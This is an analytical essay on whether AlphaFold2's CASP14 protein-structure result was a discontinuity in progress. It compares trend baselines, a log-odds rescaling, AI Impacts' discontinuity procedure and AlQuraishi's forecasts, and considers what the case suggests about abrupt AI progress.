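A linear projection of GDT_TS eventually gives impossible scores, because the scale stops at 100. At the 2016 to 2018 pace, the best free-modelling median would pass 100 after 2022. Linear projection also gives equal weight to a gain from 50 to 60 and one from 85 to 95, although the first closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100 and the second closes two thirds.

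The log-odds scale corrects for this. It replaces a score s with ln(s / (100 − s)), the natural logarithm of the points earned divided by the points missed. A score of 50 becomes 0, and the value grows without limit as the score approaches 100. On this scale, the step from 50 to 60 is 0.41 and the step from 85 to 95 is 1.21, about three times as large. For high scores, steady progress in log-odds means the number of points missed falls by roughly the same percentage each year.

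For the difficult targets, the three means convert as follows:

- 62 becomes ln(62 / 38) = 0.490.
- 66.5 becomes ln(66.5 / 33.5) = 0.686.
- 84.6 becomes ln(84.6 / 15.4) = 1.704.

The other groups gained 0.196 in two years, or 0.098 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold2's lead of 1.018 equals about 10 years of progress. The straight-line estimate of 8 years was therefore slightly too low, because each further point is harder to gain near the top.

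The formula can also allow for a practical ceiling below 100, by putting the assumed ceiling in place of 100.

| Scale | Other groups' yearly gain | AlphaFold2's lead | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS points | 2.25 | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100 | 0.098 | 1.018 | 10.4 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 95 | 0.108 | 1.249 | 11.5 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 90 | 0.123 | 1.711 | 14.0 |

Assuming a lower maximum achievable score makes AlphaFold2's lead equivalent to more years of earlier progress, because its score is then closer to that maximum. The choice of minimum score has less effect. Using 20, the score of a random model, instead of 0 lowers the estimate from 10.4 years to 9.7.

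Nothing in the history of CASP shows that progress follows a straight line in log-odds either, but the scale is a useful check on whether an answer depends on assuming that all points are equal. For the free-modelling medians, the choice of scale matters far less than the choice of baseline. Switching to log-odds raises the answer from 0.7 to 1.7 years on the 2016–2018 baseline and from 14 to 18 years on the 1994–2018 baseline, and leaves it at 48 years on the 1994–2016 baseline.

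### Template-based targets

The conversion gives strange results on the easiest targets, where earlier methods already scored close to the maximum. In the trend lines of Kryshtafovych and colleagues, AlphaFold2's gain on these targets is only about five points, from about 90 to about 95.

If earlier scores for the easiest targets were flat at 90, the five-point gain can't be converted into years. If they were rising by 0.1 points a year, the gain equals about 50 years of progress. Measuring the earlier rate over a longer period gives a smaller figure. The best models of easy targets already scored above 80 in 1996, so scores rose by at most about 0.45 points a year up to 2018, and the gain equals at least 9 years of progress.

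By that measure, a five-point gain on easy targets counts for more than the 18-point lead on difficult ones. This is because hardly anyone had been able to improve on a score of 90, not because AlphaFold2's advance was greater on easy targets. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve this problem, because a series that is flat in points is also flat in log-odds. If the true ceiling is 95, the problem gets worse, because AlphaFold2's log-odds score on the easy targets becomes infinite.

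Template-based targets as a whole include many that lack an easy template. Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019) recount in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* that progress on the whole group seemed to stall around 2014 but resumed in 2016 and continued in 2018. Between those two rounds, many of the best scores moved from below 50 to above 80. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs CASP's website, gives an average of 92 for 2020, significantly higher than in the two previous rounds. Because progress resumed after 2014, a baseline from 2014 to 2018 gives a finite number of years, while one that ends at the stall may not.

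Flat years are still a problem when all classes are combined. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* reports that the best overall median rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stagnated. If it was still 60 in 2016, AlphaFold2's rise to 92.4 equals about 51 years of progress at the average pace of 1994 to 2016, or about 16 years at the faster pace of 1994 to 2002. The number is undefined at the 2002 to 2016 pace, which was zero.

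These figures are only a rough guide. Guinness World Records does not explain where the older medians come from, and CASP did not adopt GDT_TS until 1998, so someone must have calculated the 1994 score afterwards. A round with more easy targets also has a higher overall median, even if no method has improved.

### Whether scores from different rounds are comparable

Every conversion assumes that a score of 60 means about the same in one round as in another, but each round uses new proteins. Croll and colleagues point out that this adds random noise to any comparison and can also bias it.

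The way targets are divided into evaluation units can bias the comparison by hiding some of the progress. As methods get better at orienting domains, units may become larger and more complex, which makes high scores harder to achieve. Targets have also become substantially larger since 2014. Some of the proteins in 2018 came from very large assemblies, whose other parts can influence a protein's shape without the predictors knowing about them.

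A single protein can also distort a comparison. T0999-D2, a template-based unit from 2018, belongs to a family whose members change shape considerably when they bind another molecule. Templates were available for both shapes, so a model's score depended mainly on which shape the predictors chose.

To compare rounds more fairly, assessors estimate each target's difficulty from its most suitable template, combining the share of the target the template covers with the percentage of amino acids the two have in common. Comparing the trend lines of different rounds at the same difficulty removes much of the effect of an easy or hard target set. In 2018, for example, template-based targets were somewhat easier on average than in 2016, so the rise in their raw scores overstates the improvement.

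Using the trend lines adjusts the free-modelling conversion for target difficulty. For the hardest targets, the best scores rose from around 40 before 2018 to just above 60 that year and about 85 in 2020. At the pace of the 2018 gain, they would have reached about 80 in 2020. The actual figure was about 5 points higher, equal to half a year of progress at that pace, which is close to the 0.7 years calculated from the medians. Differences between the target sets therefore do not alone explain why the estimate on that baseline is so small. However, the values are approximate, and the lines use the best model from any group.

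The assessors' difficulty scale measures only how much a template helps, not how many related sequences a target has, which also affected accuracy before AlphaFold2. Two targets rated equally difficult could therefore have differed greatly in difficulty for the methods of the time. AlQuraishi explains that methods that used related sequences already existed in 2014 but barely raised the scores that year, because most free-modelling targets had few known relatives. Part of the gain in 2016 may thus have come from a more favourable set of targets.

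The databases that predictors use also grow between rounds. According to Croll and colleagues, by 2019 the archive of known protein structures was doubling about every seven years and genome databases about every seven months. At those rates, predictors in each round have about 22% more structures and 11 times as much genomic data as in the previous round, so an unchanged method can score higher. *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments* attributes the improvement in template-based models between 2002 and 2012 partly to the larger number of known structures.

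The gain can still be converted into years of progress in accuracy despite this growth, because the earlier trend also benefited from new data. The result therefore reflects new data as well as better algorithms. New structures also change which targets belong to each class. Once a protein's relative has a known structure, the protein may no longer count as free modelling, so that class keeps losing targets that would have become easier.

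Running the old and new methods on the same proteins with the same databases would avoid most of these problems. The AI Index includes such a comparison for programs that solve logic problems, with 15 solvers from 2016 to 2020 run on the same 400 problems and the same hardware. CASP has occasional points of comparison between rounds, such as the Baker laboratory's unchanged Robetta server, but no test of the best method from every round on the same proteins and databases.

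## Whether the 2020 result counts as a discontinuity

People who agree on AlphaFold2's scores can still disagree about whether the advance was a discontinuity, partly because they define the word differently. Some mean a single step equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Others mean a result far better than informed people expected, or one that suddenly made predictions accurate enough to use. A result can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

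### Years ahead of the earlier trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an exact procedure for the first of these meanings. Its researchers divide the gain since the previous data point by the past yearly rate of progress, then subtract the years that passed between the two points. They call the step a moderate or substantial discontinuity if at least ten years remain, and a large one if at least a hundred remain. They calculate the past rate as the average between the previous data point and an earlier one chosen by judgement.

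This procedure rules out the 48-year estimate for AlphaFold2, because the estimate's baseline stops in 2016 and the previous data point is from 2018. The table shows the procedure's results for the best free-modelling medians, using scores of 20 in 1994, 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

| New point | Earlier trend | Past rate | Gain in years | Minus two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1994–2016, straight line | 0.91 points a year | 22 | 20 |
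| 2020 | 1994–2018, straight line | 1.67 points a year | 16 | 14 |
| 2020 | 1994–2018, exponential | 4.7% a year | 8 | 6 |
| 2020 | 2016–2018, straight line | 10 points a year | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Measured against a straight-line trend from 1994, AlphaFold2's result was a moderate discontinuity, equal to 14 years of earlier progress. The 2018 AlphaFold gained fewer points but was a larger discontinuity, at 20 years, because the rate of progress before it was lower. AlQuraishi put the 2018 score only about 1.6 years ahead of the trend because he measured the rate from 2012 to 2016.

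The exponential row matters because AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves when the shape of a trend is ambiguous, and the CASP medians did curve upwards. On that curve, AlphaFold2's advance equals less than ten years of earlier progress. But an exponential curve is a poor fit for a score that can't exceed 100, so the straight line is probably the better choice here.

For a gain of 27 points in two years, the discontinuity exceeds ten years only if the past rate was below 2.25 points a year. If the trend starts in 2006, the best median that year must have been above 33. A median of 35 would give a discontinuity of 11 years, and a median of 30 would give 9. The discontinuity would exceed 100 years only if the past rate was below about 0.26 points a year, which is far below any rate in the table.

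Sampling error also makes it uncertain whether the discontinuity reaches the ten-year threshold. If the true gain was between 16 and 38 points, the discontinuity was between 8 and 21 years at the 1994–2018 rate of progress.

AI Impacts also has a rule for trends that speed up. Its researchers keep the old trend as their best guess after one discontinuity, but switch to the faster trend after two in a row. If the fast rise began in 2018, AlphaFold2's result was the second jump and the old trend is still the baseline. If it began in 2016, AlphaFold2's result was the third jump and the faster trend is the baseline.

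AlQuraishi judged the 2016 gain to be about as large as the 2018 gain, which supports the earlier start. If the best median was 30 in 2014, the rise to 40 in 2016 counts as a discontinuity of 18 years, and the rise to 60 in 2018 is also a discontinuity. The new trend then runs from 30 in 2014 to 60 in 2018, or 7.5 points a year, and AlphaFold2 is only 1.6 years ahead of it.

Later free-modelling scores can't show whether AlphaFold2 was a single jump or part of a faster trend. A second gain of 27 points would have put the 2022 median at 114, above the maximum of 100, so the scores had to flatten in either case.

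AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or don't fit a consistent curve, it isn't very surprising when a new point misses any particular line. In the 37 trends AI Impacts studied, Grace counts ten robust discontinuities equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, five equal to between ten and a hundred years, and another 48 events that were less clear. AlphaFold2's result would probably belong with those 48, because the free-modelling trend had changed pace so recently and its slope is so uncertain.

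### How far the result exceeded forecasts

A forecaster can consider new methods and entrants as well as past scores. AlQuraishi is a useful example because he published a forecast after CASP13 and described his reaction to CASP14 in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*.

| When | What he expected | AlphaFold2 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, published | Mean GDT_TS of about 85 on free-modelling targets in 2022, if the trend continued | 84.6 on difficult targets |
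| 2018, recalled in 2020 | Median Cα RMSD of 4 Å in 2022 | 1.6 Å |
| 2018, recalled in 2020 | Most targets above 90 only in the late 2020s | 63% of units above 90 |
| 2020, before he saw the scores | Median GDT_TS of around 80 | 92.4 |

He held the last expectation even though he already knew that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. He assumed that the company had again done in two years what he expected to take four. He wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

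Part of this surprise comes from comparing different sets of targets. His 2018 forecast was for the free-modelling class, and in 2020 he restated it as a median score between 70 and 90 in 2022. AlphaFold2's free-modelling median of 87.0 is within that range, although it came two years early. The median over all targets, 92.4, is above the range.

The accuracy of the details surprised him more, and he recalls that he might have thought a median error of 1.6 Å impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. He also judged from the runner-up's results that his forecast of 4 Å by 2022 would have been about right without AlphaFold2, so his main mistake was underestimating DeepMind.

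AlQuraishi expected a score of 80 but gave no range, so his forecast doesn't show how surprising a score of 92.4 should have been. If his guess had a standard deviation of 10 points, the score was 1.2 standard deviations above it, which is unremarkable. If the standard deviation was 4 points, the score was 3.1 standard deviations above, which is very unlikely. He was also only one forecaster, though an unusually well-informed one.

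Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. That fits the 48-year estimate from the trend up to 2016, but not AlQuraishi's expectation that this level of accuracy was about a decade away at most. The remark is weaker evidence than a dated forecast because it describes what people would have said and appeared in DeepMind's own publicity.

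### Crossing a threshold of usefulness

Usefulness can change quickly even when accuracy rises steadily. Suppose a task needs a model that scores at least 80, and scores are normally distributed across proteins with a standard deviation of 10 points. As the average rises in 10-point steps from 60 to 90, the share of usable models rises from 2% to 16%, 50% and then 84%, with most of the increase in the last two steps.

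Conversely, a jump from 20 to 40 would have equalled about 22 years of progress at the 1994–2016 rate, but nearly all the models would still have been too poor for this task.

*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* gives the spread of AlphaFold2's errors over its 93 predictions:

| Share of predictions | Cα error below | All-atom error below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 Å | 1.5 Å |
| 50% | 1.6 Å | 2.1 Å |
| 75% | 2.5 Å | 3 Å |

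Whether AlphaFold2 crossed the threshold depends on the use. AlQuraishi argues that many biological questions need an accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å, which he thinks AlphaFold2 can reach for more than 90% of single protein chains whose shape doesn't depend on other molecules. Drug discovery often needs errors of less than 1 Å and the structure of the protein with a small molecule attached, but AlphaFold2 predicted only the protein on its own.

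He also asked biologists on Twitter how they felt about AlphaFold2's accuracy. About 80% were pretty or very excited and about 10% were unimpressed. He calls this evidence very unscientific, but it fits the view that AlphaFold2 was accurate enough for many purposes and not for others. AlphaFold2 also helped solve crystal structures, which is better evidence of a new use because almost no model of a hard target had been accurate enough to do this before 2020.

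AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk at the CASP14 conference contained almost no detail about the method, so other laboratories could not immediately rebuild it. Most biologists could benefit only after DeepMind released its code. Even then, AlQuraishi expected the effects on biology to take years and perhaps decades. He also doubted that drug discovery would change much in the short term, since most of its cost comes at later stages.

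AlQuraishi thought the larger change was in what researchers knew to be possible. Before AlphaFold2, nobody could tell whether accurate prediction was a year, a decade or a century away. Afterwards, he regarded most of the remaining problems, including protein complexes and unnatural amino acids, as engineering, where experts know roughly what to do even if the work is enormous. He still considered how a chain moves as it folds to be a scientific problem. Such a change can be sudden whatever the earlier trend in scores, but it can't be measured, and he accepted that thoughtful people can disagree about whether to call the result a solution.

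### The argument and its weakest points

The case for calling AlphaFold2's result a discontinuity, in the sense of many years of progress at once, has four premises:

- Progress before 2020 was slow.
- AlphaFold2 exceeded the earlier trend by a decade or more in a single round.
- Scores from different rounds are comparable.
- GDT_TS measures something that researchers wanted.

Progress was slow over the long run, but scores on hard targets were already rising quickly in 2016 and 2018, just before AlphaFold2. Someone who calls the progress slow can reply that nobody had good reason to expect the fast pace to last. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi wrote that waiting would not help because new protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate. This reply explains why forecasters distrusted the fast trend, but the trend did continue, which counts in favour of anyone who had taken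 it seriously.

The premise that AlphaFold2 made a decade or more of progress in one round is weak, because its gain could equal either more or fewer than ten years of earlier progress, depending on the starting year and the shape of the trend. Rivals were improving too, so some of the gain since 2018 might have happened without DeepMind. But they gained only about 2.25 points a year on difficult targets, which accounts for only a small part of AlphaFold2's gain.

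AlQuraishi initially worried that the 2020 targets might have been easy, but they turned out to be harder than usual, which would have hidden some of AlphaFold2's true gain. On the straight-line trend from 1994 to 2018, a gain of 20 points would have put AlphaFold2 ten years ahead, and it gained 27. Easier targets would have had to add more than seven points for the true gain to fall below 20. This weakens the objection that the round was easy, though chance differences between small sets of proteins could still account for seven points.

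GDT_TS doesn't fully measure what matters to biologists. It averages over a whole protein, but they often care about a few atoms, such as those at the site where an enzyme carries out its reaction, and may want to know how a mutation changes the structure. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that good agreement elsewhere can hide an error in the part that matters. AlphaFold2's lead is larger on stricter scores and side-chain scores than on GDT_TS, so the advance isn't an artifact of choosing GDT_TS. But in 2020 AlQuraishi was unsure whether AlphaFold2 would capture the effect of small changes in sequence, and the main CASP scores don't test this.

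AI Impacts avoids measures that are obscure or were constructed to contain a jump. GDT_TS is clearly neither, since CASP had used it for more than 20 years and rival laboratories were trying to raise their scores on it. Of the four premises, the two about the earlier trend are the hardest to defend, because both depend on how much weight to give the 2016 and 2018 rounds.

### The effect of testing every two years

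CASP is held every two years, so its results rise in steps even if methods improve steadily. These steps alone can't produce a discontinuity under AI Impacts' procedure, which subtracts the time elapsed from the years of progress a gain represents. A field that improves by 1.67 points a year gains 3.3 points between rounds, or two years of progress, and subtracting the two years that passed leaves zero.

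However, infrequent testing can make many small gains appear as one large step. Suppose DeepMind's best system improved evenly from 60 to 87 over the 24 months between rounds, and someone had tested it every month. Each test would have shown a gain of 1.125 points, or about eight months of progress at the old rate. That is about seven months more progress than expected in one month, far below the ten-year threshold. Over 24 months, the extra progress would still add up to the same 14 years.

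AI Impacts dates progress to the end of a period if nobody knows when within that period it happened, so it assigns the whole gain to 2020. The monthly record shows the same total gain, but as a short period of very fast growth instead of a single discontinuity.

The known history of DeepMind's work suggests continuing improvement rather than one sudden success. AlQuraishi describes it as about four years of research. DeepMind changed its method halfway through the 2018 round, when it found that a much simpler way of folding the chain was accurate enough, and it retrained AlphaFold2 during the 2020 round. This history doesn't include a monthly record of accuracy. The weekly benchmark CAMEO can track progress between CASP rounds, but only for methods whose developers enter them.

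The two-year cycle may also affect progress. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Jinbo Xu's group had good predictions of the distances between residues in 2018 but only a simple program for building models from them, while Yang Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but cruder predictions of which residues touch. The groups competed and worked largely in secret, so neither benefited from the other's strength. AlQuraishi thought that, without DeepMind, the gain from combining the two approaches might not have appeared until 2020.

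A blog post on his account, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, notes that such secrecy leaves the field as a whole with an update only every two years. A large team that shares ideas internally can make several improvements in that time, which look like one jump from outside. The change was therefore sudden for biologists who had no access to DeepMind's intermediate versions.

### The effect of DeepMind's resources

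DeepMind also increased the effort that went into a single method. Suppose each million dollars spent on a method raises its score by one point. If spending rises from $2 million to $14 million a year, the gain rises from 2 to 14 points a year, even though each dollar achieves no more than before. The trend in scores over time would then show a break, even though scores would still rise in a straight line with total spending.

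In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind trained the system on roughly 128 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for several weeks. He considers this a lot by academic standards but not surprising for such a problem. Predicting each protein's structure took 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours or days, which puzzled him because nothing he knew about the method seemed to require so much computation.

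He gives more weight to the team and its organisation. DeepMind's staff were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the CASP14 abstract. Academic laboratories have a steady turnover of students and reward individual achievement, which makes such coordination difficult.

These resources help to explain the advance, but they don't disqualify it as a discontinuity, because AI Impacts' definition depends on how far a measure moved, not why. They matter more for predicting later progress. A field can move from small laboratories to a large coordinated team only once, so a jump caused by that move is a poor guide to progress afterwards.

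DeepMind's arrival can't by itself account for the 2020 result, because the company first entered CASP in 2018 and its second gain was larger than its first. AlQuraishi had warned in 2018 that the benefit of its arrival might not be repeated. Two more years of concentrated work by the same organisation may still account for much of the 2020 gain.

### What the case shows about progress in AI

AI Impacts collected its cases to judge whether AI is likely to improve abruptly, including on the way to human-level capabilities. AlphaFold2 is relevant because it is an AI system and its task had a public score and a long history.

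People who expect abrupt progress can argue that a precursor may reveal little about how useful its successor will be. The 2018 AlphaFold was already the best system on about a third of targets, but its models of hard proteins were rarely accurate enough to replace an experiment. Someone who looked only at practical uses would have had almost no warning that, two years later, most of AlphaFold2's models would be close to experimental accuracy.

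The case for a discontinuity allows for earlier work on similar ideas. AlQuraishi and another group had each built networks that learned the whole path from sequence to structure, though neither was competitive. His laboratory had also spent two years on networks that work directly with atoms in three dimensions, an approach he believed AlphaFold2 shared. If combining such ideas can achieve far more than anyone had achieved with each alone, then steady progress in the ideas is compatible with a sudden change in what a system can do. AlQuraishi knew both the ideas and DeepMind's record, but he still underestimated the 2020 result.

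People who expect gradual progress can answer that the jump was partly predictable, because extending the line through the 2016 and 2018 scores comes within seven points of the actual free-modelling median in 2020. They can also argue that the jump was possible because few people had worked on the problem with comparable resources and coordination. Once several large companies invest heavily in the same goal, they will already have made the easy improvements, so one company is less likely to pull so far ahead. On this view, economic effects are a better measure than a benchmark, and AlQuraishi expected those effects to arrive slowly.

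One weakness of the trend-line answer is that it is easy to choose the right line once the result is known. AlQuraishi drew a similar line in 2018 and saw no real reason to believe it. The view that the advance was abrupt also relies on a case chosen after the fact. People discuss AlphaFold2 because it was so striking, and a few of the many things AI researchers measure would show large jumps even if most progress were smooth. AI Impacts acknowledges the same problem in its own collection of cases, which can't show how common discontinuities are because it was built by looking for likely ones.

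The two views can also be tested against forecasts made before AlphaFold2. If progress is usually gradual, forecasters who extrapolated recent scores should have done better than those who expected either stagnation or a leap. AlQuraishi's published extrapolation did quite well on the hardest targets, but his unpublished expectations about fine detail did badly. One forecaster's mixed record isn't enough to choose between the views. A fair test would need many probabilistic forecasts recorded before the results came out.
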